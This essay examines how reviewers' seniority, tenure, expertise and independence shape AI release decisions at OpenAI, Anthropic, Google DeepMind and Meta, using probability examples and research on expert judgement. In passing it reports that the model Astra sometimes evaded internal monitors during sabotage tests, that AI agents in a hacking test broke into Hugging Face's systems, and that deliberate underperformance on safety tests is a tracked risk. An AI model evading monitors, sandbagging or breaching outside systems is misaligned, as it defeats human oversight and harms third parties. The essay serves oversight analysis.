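# How reviewers' seniority and tenure affect AI safety gatekeeping

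## What AI release reviews decide, and what seniority and tenure mean

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually check a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. A release board is any body that reviews a model at that point and can block the release, delay it or formally advise against it. Some boards consist of the company's own managers and safety staff, while others are made up of its directors or people outside the company. Board members often have to judge harms that nobody has yet seen, and a company can give that work to people with long experience or to newcomers. Experience may help reviewers recognise danger, but it may also leave them with an idea of danger that doesn't fit the newest models. Researchers have studied this problem in panels that award research grants, in ethics boards and in standards bodies, but apparently not yet in AI release boards,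 so their findings apply to AI only by analogy.

### What a release board receives

The rules for these reviews come mostly from documents that the companies write for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model-testing group METR, compares the policies of twelve developers. They share some basic parts: thresholds of ability beyond which a model needs new protections, security against theft of the model, and limits on how the company deploys it. Laws such as California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act have built on these documents, according to the research institute GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

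OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such procedure, which covers only "severe harm", meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the capacity of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report. Reviewers can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

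A model that crosses a threshold needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to a protection, gives evidence of how well the protections work, and estimates the remaining risk. The reviewers can then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions. OpenAI wants the reviewers' demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so in practice a refusal will tend to delay a release or change its form.

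Even plentiful evidence can be hard to interpret. Before releasing its model Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested whether people could trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of those requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. No formula turns such results into a release decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, objected that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly set no level of assurance. That leaves much to the reviewers' discretion, so their habits and histories can affect the decision.

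### Veto and advice

A board with a veto can stop a release, while an advisory board can only give the person who decides a reason to stop it. OpenAI's internal reviewers advise the company's leadership, which makes the final decision and can do so without them, though the board of directors may reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer normally decide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the directors and an outside trust to consent only when a major role in the case for going ahead is played by "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already create.

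In an advisory system, executives can overrule an adviser who objects without good reason. They are much less likely to notice a hazard that no adviser has pointed out to them, so the system offers some protection against needless objections but rather little against missed dangers.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false clearance happens when a board approves a model that turns out to be dangerous. For example, a board might release a model that did poorly on biology tests, and a user with little training might then use it to learn the missing steps for making a known toxin. A false veto happens when a board blocks a model that would have been safe. For example, a board might block a model because it fears the model's hacking skill, even though the safeguards would have worked, and hospitals would then lack a tool that could have found flaws in their software.

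Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the loss from releasing it if it is dangerous, and *B* the loss from withholding it if it is safe. The average loss is *p* × *H* from release and (1 − *p*) × *B* from withholding, so withholding is the better choice once *p* exceeds *B* / (*B* + *H*). If *H* is 99 times *B*, the threshold is 1%. Reviewers who agree on *H* and *B* can still disagree about whether *p* is 0.5% or 2%, and an unfamiliar harm has no track record that would settle the question.

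Review errors are also hard to count afterwards. When reviewers wrongly veto a model, there is almost no evidence of the mistake, because nobody learns how the withheld model would have behaved. A wrong decision to clear a model is discovered only if harm follows and somebody connects it to the model, and until then it looks the same as a sound decision.

Many decisions also fall between approval and refusal. OpenAI planned at first to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers, and warned that its extra safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. A restricted release like this can be too loose for some users and too strict for others.

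### What makes a risk novel

A novel risk is a way of causing harm for which reviewers have no close past case. OpenAI made nearly the same distinction in 2025 between its two capability thresholds. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a "Critical" capability creates a real danger of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI also says that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

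Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1, it had firmer evidence from expert-led tests, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack on the underlying computer. Reviewers of such a model have no earlier case to go by, but they have a written description of what to look for.

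Hazards are harder to catch outside the places where people have decided to look. Earlier in 2026, AI agents running one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), before the company tightened its rules, it concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. After the incident, OpenAI widened the monitoring and paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

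Who sat on a release board would probably have made little difference in that case. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from a group that tests models for deception, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A board that sees only the finished model can miss such a hazard even if its members have good judgment.

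### Five properties of a reviewer

Calling a reviewer "experienced" can mean several things. Helen Marsh, an invented reviewer, has worked in computer security for twenty-five years. She joined an AI company nine years ago, is now one of its vice-presidents and owns shares in it. In the spring she joined its release board, which is about to review a model with unusual skill in virology.

| Property | What it means | Marsh |
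|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Rank, status or years in the field | High: a vice-president with twenty-five years in security |
| Tenure | Time served on the reviewing body | A few months |
| Years in the organisation | Time spent working there in any role | Nine |
| Expertise | Knowledge of the subject under review | High for hacking, low for virology |
| Independence | Freedom from ties that could reward one verdict | Low: a salary and shares |

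Marsh would count as a veteran in a study that measured experience by years of work, but as a novice in one that measured it by time on the board. She is also an insider, meaning a reviewer who works for the organisation under review or has a long history there. If she resigned, sold her shares and kept her seat on the board for another six years, she would have a longer tenure and no financial ties, but she would still be an insider because of her history and would still know little about virology.

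Anthropic has separate requirements for expertise and independence when it chooses outside reviewers for its risk reports. Reviewers must have significant experience with tests for dangerous abilities, and should know how such tests can mislead. To count as independent, they must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there. The company also looks for people whose reputation and income give them reason to be candid, which rules out a firm that earns all its income from Anthropic and similar companies.

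Some reviewers work inside a company without being its employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work within OpenAI for four months, with defined limits on what they may see. They get a closer view than most outsiders, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols. Still, Apollo's staff start with an existing relationship to OpenAI, because the two organizations had done joint research before.

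### Why veterans and newcomers are hard to compare

A company's records could show veterans on its release board missing twice as many hazards as newcomers even if long service had changed nobody. Such a gap alone would therefore not prove that long service dulls judgement.

One possible cause is selection. If reviewers who often object get frustrated and leave, or executives decline to reappoint them, the remaining veterans will be lenient as a group even though no individual has become more lenient. Selection can also make veterans look better, if a company drops its weakest reviewers early and keeps the best. Workload matters too, because senior people tend to have other duties. A vice-president who reads a long safeguards report in an hour may miss what a junior colleague finds in two days. The remedy for that might be more reading time rather than new reviewers.

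Veterans may also get harder cases. Suppose that every reviewer misses 5% of hazardous routine updates and 20% of hazardous models with unfamiliar abilities. The chair sends the difficult models to the veterans, so that of every 100 hazardous models they review, 80 are unfamiliar and 20 are routine. Newcomers get the opposite mix. The veterans will miss 17 of every 100 hazardous models and the newcomers 8, although they are equally skilled.

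The rules also change, so the effect of when a reviewer started can be mistaken for an effect of tenure. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. A reviewer who trained under the first version learned a different test from one who started after the rewrite, and the two might disagree for that reason alone.

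A fairer comparison would follow the same reviewers for years, assign cases at random and record how long each reviewer spends on them. Release boards probably decide too few cases for such a study, and they do much of their work in private.

### The problem of transfer

Grant panels decide far more cases than AI release reviews do, which makes them easier to study. But their results should be applied to release reviews with care, because a stubborn reviewer does a different kind of harm on a grant panel. A panel member who clings to old views finds a new research idea implausible and gives it a low score. If the panel rejects a good idea as a result, it has made the equivalent of a false veto.

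On a release board, the unfamiliar claim usually comes from the person who objects. The team that wants to release a model can argue that it resembles earlier models that caused no trouble, while the objector has to argue for a harm that nobody has yet seen. A member who clings to old views finds that harm implausible and votes for release, which is a false clearance if the hazard is real. Asking for more proof of unfamiliar claims than of familiar ones can therefore make a release board too lax, although it can make a grant panel too strict.

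How far this goes depends on who bears the burden of proof, which can shift within a single review. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model's scores stay below the warning level, reviewers may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action, so anyone who still suspects a hazard has to make the case. Once the model crosses a threshold, the burden falls on those who want to release it, because reviewers must be confident that the safeguards suffice. A sceptical reviewer could therefore be lenient when judging capability and demanding when judging safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI shifted the burden earlier by tightening its controls when it had only failed to rule out the Critical level.

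Old views can also lead reviewers to block a release. A reviewer who learned years ago to fear some ability may cause false vetoes by still objecting to it after the safeguards have improved. Other people dislike unfamiliar things without particularly doubting unfamiliar claims, and on a release board they would distrust the new model itself. Low scores for novel grant proposals do not alone show whether reviewers doubted the claims or disliked the novelty, because either would lower the score. The difference matters on a release board, where doubt about a new hazard would favour release but dislike of a new model would favour blocking it.

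## Who sits on the labs' release boards, and for how long

At OpenAI and Anthropic, several bodies share the power to judge a release. OpenAI's internal review group, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), consists of company leaders from different departments. It ranks below the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an outside trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors, also has a say in some decisions. Google DeepMind has internal review councils, and Meta leaves the decision to senior managers.

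| Body | Who appoints it | Term | Power over a release | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: SAG | The chief executive or a delegate | One year, renewable with no stated limit | Advises; the chief executive or a delegate decides | Members, current chair, number of reappointments |
| OpenAI: SSC | Members come from the Foundation's board | None published | Can require safeguards or halt a release | The contract behind that power; which models it delayed |
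| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | None published | Decides with the chief executive | How often the officer has objected |
| Anthropic: LTBT | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company | One year, renewable | Must approve when marginal risk is a major part of the case | The trust agreement |
| Google DeepMind: councils | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A governance body must accept the safety argument | Full membership, refusals |
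| Meta: senior managers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Decide | Names |

### OpenAI's advisory group

Under rules from April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, picks the members and chair of the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve one-year terms, and the chief executive or delegate may reappoint them "to ensure there is continuity of knowledge and experience". OpenAI also wants "fresh and timely perspectives" in the group and expects the chair to rotate.

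Members appointed for one-year terms can serve much longer if they are reappointed. If leadership reappoints each member with probability *r* every year, the average member serves 1 / (1 − *r*) years. That is two years if *r* is 50%, five if it is 80% and ten if it is 90%. OpenAI has not published its reappointment rate, so the one-year term alone doesn't show whether the group's membership changes constantly or hardly at all.

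The chair's background matters more than that of the other members, because the chair makes any final decision the group needs. In 2025 the chair had worked at OpenAI for five years, but the SAG had existed only since December 2023. OpenAI has since issued a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet Californian and European law. It does not name the chair and refers readers to the 2025 document for the details of how OpenAI governs releases, so it is unclear whether the post has rotated as planned.

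Members' ideas of danger affect safety testing well before a model reaches them. OpenAI builds its tests around threat models, which are written accounts of how an AI system could cause severe harm, and the SAG approves these accounts. The company closely tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or irreversible. A novel risk can easily fail to be measurable, since nobody may yet know how to test for it. OpenAI puts some such risks on a separate research list, which in 2025 included a model's ability to underperform on purpose during safety tests and its ability to undermine the safeguards around it. The SAG judges whether the results of that research justify a change in the company's practice, so a group that found an unfamiliar danger far-fetched could leave it on the research list for a long time.

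The SAG can consult outside specialists, for example in biology, who need not know much about AI. Leadership can decide without the SAG, so a member who opposes a release can't delay it by asking for another meeting. The chief executive can overrule members and also decides, directly or through a delegate, whether each one serves another year. This may make members cautious about objecting, although there is no public evidence that anyone has lost a seat for doing so.

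Critics also worry about the legal standing of the SAG's duties. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, compares OpenAI's older rules with its 2026 rules. Only the 2026 rules expose OpenAI to penalties in California if it breaks them, but they don't assign the SAG its job of judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI says that both documents describe its practice and that it will keep using the older one. The critics are right that the older document's fuller description of the SAG's work has less legal force, but that alone doesn't show that the group does less work.

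### The committee that can halt a release

When OpenAI made the SSC independent of management in September 2024, the committee had four members, most of them senior people who were new to the board. Adam D'Angelo had been an OpenAI director since 2018. The other three had joined in 2024: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who became the committee's chair; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer.

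The formal power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) grew in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for commitments. According to Not For Private Gain, the SSC may now require safeguards, including halting a release, and its chair may sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though the chair may observe the company's board meetings. The company's directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as matters of safety and security.

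In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, giving the best available evidence of how the committee behaves. He said that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that many other times its requests for more data before a final review had delayed one. He also said that nobody had pushed back. He had then been a director for less than two years. His testimony shows that the committee doesn't simply approve whatever it receives, but he did not publicly say which hazards prompted the two requests. They may have concerned familiar risks that staff had tested too little, in which case they are not evidence of how the committee handles novel risks.

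The critics doubt that the SSC has the means to look for hazards itself. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's, testified at the same trial that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety". Unless the SSC has help that OpenAI hasn't announced, its members depend on reports from the staff whose work they are supposed to check, and will mostly see the hazards that the staff thought worth reporting.

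The overlap between OpenAI's two boards also raises doubt about independence. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had promised the attorneys general a second by late October. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the SSC in September. He will attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment appears to fulfil the promise.

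Christiano is hard to place as an insider or an outsider. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He then founded a research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He joins the SSC five years after leaving OpenAI, with long expertise, but has not served on it before. The Foundation presents him as an independent voice who will challenge prevailing assumptions. But he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, so he may have to judge safeguards that grew out of his own research.

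Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where, according to the announcement, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The announcement lists no recusals from SSC matters.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, one person does much of the work that OpenAI assigns to a group. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it in unclear cases, and makes sure the company's safety work has enough resources. Staff can report suspected breaches to the officer, but a complaint about the officer's own conduct must reach a board member.

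A novel risk is most likely to be an unclear case, because nobody had it in mind when writing the rules. At Anthropic, the person who interprets the rules for such a case also helps make the decision and can propose the next version of the rules. The directors must approve any change to the rules, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In an ordinary case, however, they receive the risk report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it.

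Sam McCandlish held the post until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over. The policy attaches the duties to the office and sets no term, so it doesn't show whether Kaplan still holds the post. Both men are co-founders, as is Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Of the published arrangements, this one best fits the picture of long-serving insiders, at least by years in the organisation. The office has existed only since about 2023, when Anthropic adopted its first policy.

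Anthropic's experts draft the risk report, and the company asks other employees for criticism before the two executives decide. It shares the final report without redactions with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had promised to share it with all staff who hold regular clearance. It attributed the change to the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. Two hundred readers include many who are junior or new, so the review draws on a wider range of experience than that of the two executives alone. The directors and trustees also receive the internal feedback, so they can at least see objections that the executives rejected.

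### Anthropic's trustees

The LTBT is a different sort of body from the SAG. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Anthropic published in 2023, describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Anthropic later added that trustees select new members "in consultation with the company" and receive pay only for their time and service. Self-election protects trustees from a chief executive who wants more compliant ones. It could also let trustees keep choosing people who think as they do, but so far the membership has changed too quickly for that to be the main worry.

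Of the founding trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, was still there in July 2026. Christiano was one of the other four, so he has now helped to oversee both companies. The lawyer and former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and left in August to become an executive at Anthropic. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that the four trustees were Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Chris Stubbs, with one seat empty. Bernanke had joined in July and Stubbs had just been named, so two of the four had served for about three months or less.

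The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are highly distinguished. Bernanke has a Nobel Prize in economics, and Stubbs helped to discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Anthropic linked Bernanke's appointment to questions about how AI changes the economy and Fontaine's to national security. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, praised Stubbs for following the evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field. That habit would be useful when considering an unfamiliar hazard, but it is no substitute for knowing how safety tests of AI models can mislead. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, made the point more sharply in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calling the LTBT "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

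Anthropic said that Cuéllar had stepped down from the Trust to join the company, where he is the first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, the Trust's ban on owning shares does not cover the tie created when a trustee leaves after a short term for a senior post at the company, and a trustee's formal independence can end within months.

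The trustees influence a particular release mostly indirectly, by electing directors who oversee the executives. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), counted seven seats on Anthropic's board in early October: four for the Trust to fill, two that belonged to Dario and Daniela Amodei, and one for an investors' representative. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. Until the trustees fill that seat, he decides any vote that splits three to three between their directors and the others.

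In the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its planned public share sale, Anthropic said that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would continue to elect a majority of the board, while the founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so it is hard to check how well the trustees are protected.

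The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now have a larger role in safety reviews. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), in April 2026 the trust gained regular briefings and the right to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. New trustees can use these rights to make up for what they don't know, provided they recognise when they need help.

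### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

Anthropic has specified the expertise and independence that outside reviewers must have. It must use at least one when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The trustees can ask for a review in other cases.

Timing limits what such a reviewer can prevent. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the directors and trustees, normally after the executives have approved it, and then has 30 days to comment. By then the model may already be in use. Anthropic says it usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback while staff are still working on the report, and hopes to have the full outside review finished before the directors and trustees consider the report. For now, it calls the practice an experiment.

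Anthropic has to give reviewers a nearly unredacted report, and they can publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality. They should therefore be able to point out a hazard that insiders have overlooked, even if too late for the first release. The policy doesn't limit how many consecutive reports the same organisation may review. A reviewer who came back every few months would understand the company's models better each time and also get to know the people who make them.

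### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind described two of its councils in April 2025. Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks research and projects against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of systems that match or exceed people at most mental tasks and recommends precautions. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Ibrahim joined it in 2018.

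When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company governance council must accept that argument before general release. The councils' known leaders are senior insiders, but their seniority doesn't show how long they have served on the councils. Google DeepMind has disclosed less about the other members, how long members serve, and how often a council has refused a model.

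Meta discloses even less. Its February 2025 framework gave senior decision-makers the final judgement on a model's risk, but did not name them or specify how long they serve. Without this information, outsiders cannot compare reviewers by experience.

### How much long service there is

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had no members before 2023, so nobody on them can have served much more than three years. On an older committee, a member of three years might count as fairly new. Reviewers at the two labs have mostly not had time to become entrenched, at least on the boards themselves.

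Members of these bodies are senior and, in several cases, have spent years in the organisation. A co-founder who approves releases at Anthropic has known the company since 2021, and the SAG's chair in 2025 had known OpenAI since about 2020. The trustees have decades of achievement in other fields. Studies of senior experts and of insiders are therefore a better guide to these boards than studies of members who have kept the same seat for ten years. Google DeepMind's councils may be an exception, but we can't tell without their members' dates of service.

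Tenure may also be better measured in reviews than in years. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing models more often than ever, so two years on the SAG could involve a great many reviews. Members might form habits much faster there than on a committee that considers a few cases a year. But the rules these reviewers work under change so often that old habits have little time to become fixed. During Cuéllar's roughly seven months as a trustee, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy, including a complete rewrite. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

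### Departures of safety staff

A run of departures suggests that OpenAI may have too few long-serving safety staff rather than too many. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team they had led, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. Aleksander Madry moved to other work that July. He was the first head of the Preparedness team, which tests models for the dangers that the SAG reviews. John Schulman, another co-founder, left in August, and Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October after six years. Lilian Weng, a vice-president responsible for safety, left in November after almost seven years.

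The losses have continued. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026, and Not For Private Gain describes significant turnover among the company's safety staff. OpenAI was also reported in August 2026 to have split up its Preparedness team, but that account is disputed. Even if the report is accurate, moving people between teams differs from losing them, because they could take their knowledge of past reviews with them.

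A list of well-known people who left is limited evidence because it omits everyone who stayed. OpenAI has also grown a great deal since 2024, and it has not published the average tenure of its safety staff or said which of those who left had sat on the SAG. Leike and Schulman both took their experience to a competitor, Anthropic. Still, several of the people who knew OpenAI's early safety work best were no longer there to review its later models. When Leike left, he wrote that safety had taken second place to products. If many who share that view leave, the remaining veterans may be the more lenient ones.

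Warning signs did not prevent OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, staff had seen early signs of unusual behaviour by the AI agents, but the company did not grasp what they meant, and the employees who responded to a later sign advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Those employees were not a release board, and OpenAI has not disclosed how long they had worked there, so the incident is an example of a missed novel risk but not evidence about tenure. It is not known whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier signs. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the investigation.

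## How experience changes one reviewer's judgement of an unfamiliar risk

Most known members of the labs' release boards have had long careers but have served on the boards for only a few years. Long practice improves some kinds of judgement, but in others it only makes people more confident. Which of these happens depends largely on whether their work has let them find out when they were wrong.

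### When experience builds skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two tried to settle their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that expert intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains reliable cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

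Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the cues they used by questioning them about particular cases. Some cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Long-term political forecasting is at the other extreme. The experts whom Philip Tetlock followed for many years did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible.

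Reviewers deciding whether to release a model get prompt feedback on some judgements and very little on others. A reviewer who expects a safeguard to hold may learn within days of the launch that users have found a way around it. A reviewer who suspects that a model can do more than the first tests showed finds out when the next round of testing is finished. These questions come up with nearly every model, so reviewers can learn from the answers. But events in which a model helps somebody kill thousands of people are so rare that a reviewer could be wrong about the odds for a whole career without noticing.

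After twenty reviews, a board member might be good at judging tests and safeguards but no better than before at judging rare catastrophes. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Neither the experts nor the people watching them can easily see where the skill ends. Confidence is a poor guide because it often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how reliable it is. A reviewer who has correctly predicted the failure of several safeguards may feel just as sure when judging a new biological risk.

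People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. Release reviewers may instead prevent the harm they predict. If they demand strong safeguards and no harm follows, they can't tell whether the safeguards prevented it or the model was harmless anyway. One reviewer may then trust the safeguards too much, and another may decide that the original fear was silly.

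Experience clearly helps a reviewer notice that a risk is unfamiliar. A reviewer has to know what ordinary test results look like to pick out a strange one, and to a newcomer most results may look strange. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar category as a mark of real expertise. Some physicians have this ability, and they respond to such cases by deliberately searching for the true diagnosis. But a reviewer who notices that a risk is unfamiliar may still not know how to judge it. Firefighters who read most burning buildings well may never have had a chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when its supports have lost their heat shielding. The professionals who are best at admitting these limits, including weather forecasters and engineers, tend to get clear feedback and to suffer directly for their errors. Release reviewers get less of this feedback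 on catastrophic risks and suffer less directly for misjudging them.

### Sixty harmless releases

A long and honest record can make a veteran slow to react, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two reviewers start with no idea how often new models cause serious harm, so each considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The veteran has since seen 60 releases and the newcomer 5, all harmless. Under the rules of probability, a reviewer who starts this way and then sees *n* harmless releases should estimate a 1 / (*n* + 2) chance that the next one will cause serious harm. That is 1/62 for the veteran and 1/7 for the newcomer.

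Testers now find a warning sign in a new model. The sign is ten times as likely to appear in a dangerous model as in a safe one, so both reviewers should multiply their odds of danger by ten. The veteran's odds rise from 1:61 to 10:61, a probability of about 14%. The newcomer's rise from 1:6 to 10:6, a probability of about 63%. Both reviewers have read the sign the same way and done the arithmetic correctly.

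| Reviewer | Past cases counted | Chance of danger before the sign | Chance after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 60 | 1.6% | 14% |
| Newcomer | 5 | 14% | 63% |
| Veteran who discounts old cases | 6 | 12.5% | 59% |

The last row covers a model so different from its predecessors that each old case is only a tenth as informative to the veteran as before. The 60 cases then count as 6, and the veteran's estimate after the warning sign rises to about 59%, close to the newcomer's original figure. The veteran's error comes from treating the 60 harmless releases as the same kind of case as the new model, not from having seen them. An ethics board can make a similar error when it judges a new study by an old decision. To be consistent, the newcomer should discount old cases too, which would raise the newcomer's estimate to 87%.

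If the new model is an ordinary update, the veteran is right. Suppose 1 in 62 such updates is dangerous, and the sign appears in half of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Among 620 updates, 10 are dangerous, and the sign appears in 5 of those and in about 30 safe ones. About six in seven alarms are false, as the veteran's 14% implies. A newcomer who blocked every flagged update would wrongly block about 30 safe ones to stop 5 dangerous ones.

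Thirty false vetoes might still be justified. After the warning sign, both reviewers' estimates of the risk are far above 1%, the threshold for blocking a release when a dangerous release is 99 times as bad as a needless veto. They will disagree about what to do only if the threshold lies between the veteran's estimate of 14% and the newcomer's of 63%. If the harm is only three times as bad as the delay, for example, the threshold is 25%, and the veteran would release the model while the newcomer would block it. A veteran's calm may therefore matter less than it seems to for the very worst harms, provided the board takes the size of the harm seriously.

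The newcomer's alarm also comes largely from a very pessimistic starting assumption. Somebody who regards every rate of harm as equally likely expects half of all new models to be dangerous before seeing any. If both reviewers had instead started by expecting harm from 1 model in 100, as firmly as if they had seen a hundred past cases, the veteran's estimate after the warning sign would be about 6% and the newcomer's about 9%. The gap between them in the first version came mostly from how little the newcomer knew, which a newcomer can partly fix by reading the board's files.

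The calculation leaves out other differences between real reviewers. The veteran has had 60 chances to see how often the warning sign turns up in harmless models, so they should have a better idea of how strongly it indicates danger. But if some of those 60 models did damage that nobody noticed, the veteran is counting too many safe cases.

There is no formula for how much a veteran reviewer should discount old cases, but it probably depends a good deal on what the reviewer remembers about them. If earlier models were safe because they couldn't guide a beginner through a long laboratory procedure, a reviewer who knows this will see that the reason no longer holds for a model that can. Another reviewer with the same tenure who remembers only that the earlier models caused no trouble won't see this.

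### Reviewers who protect their reputations

So far the two reviewers have said what they believe, but concern for their reputations might lead them not to. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project while other people judge the manager's ability from those decisions. Able managers learn fast, so they respond strongly to what they find out. A new manager who wants to look able therefore overreacts to new information. Later, a sharp change of course would suggest that the earlier decisions rested on poor information, so the manager becomes too conservative and sticks with old investments despite new evidence. In the model, the wish to look competent is enough to produce both effects, however the manager is paid.

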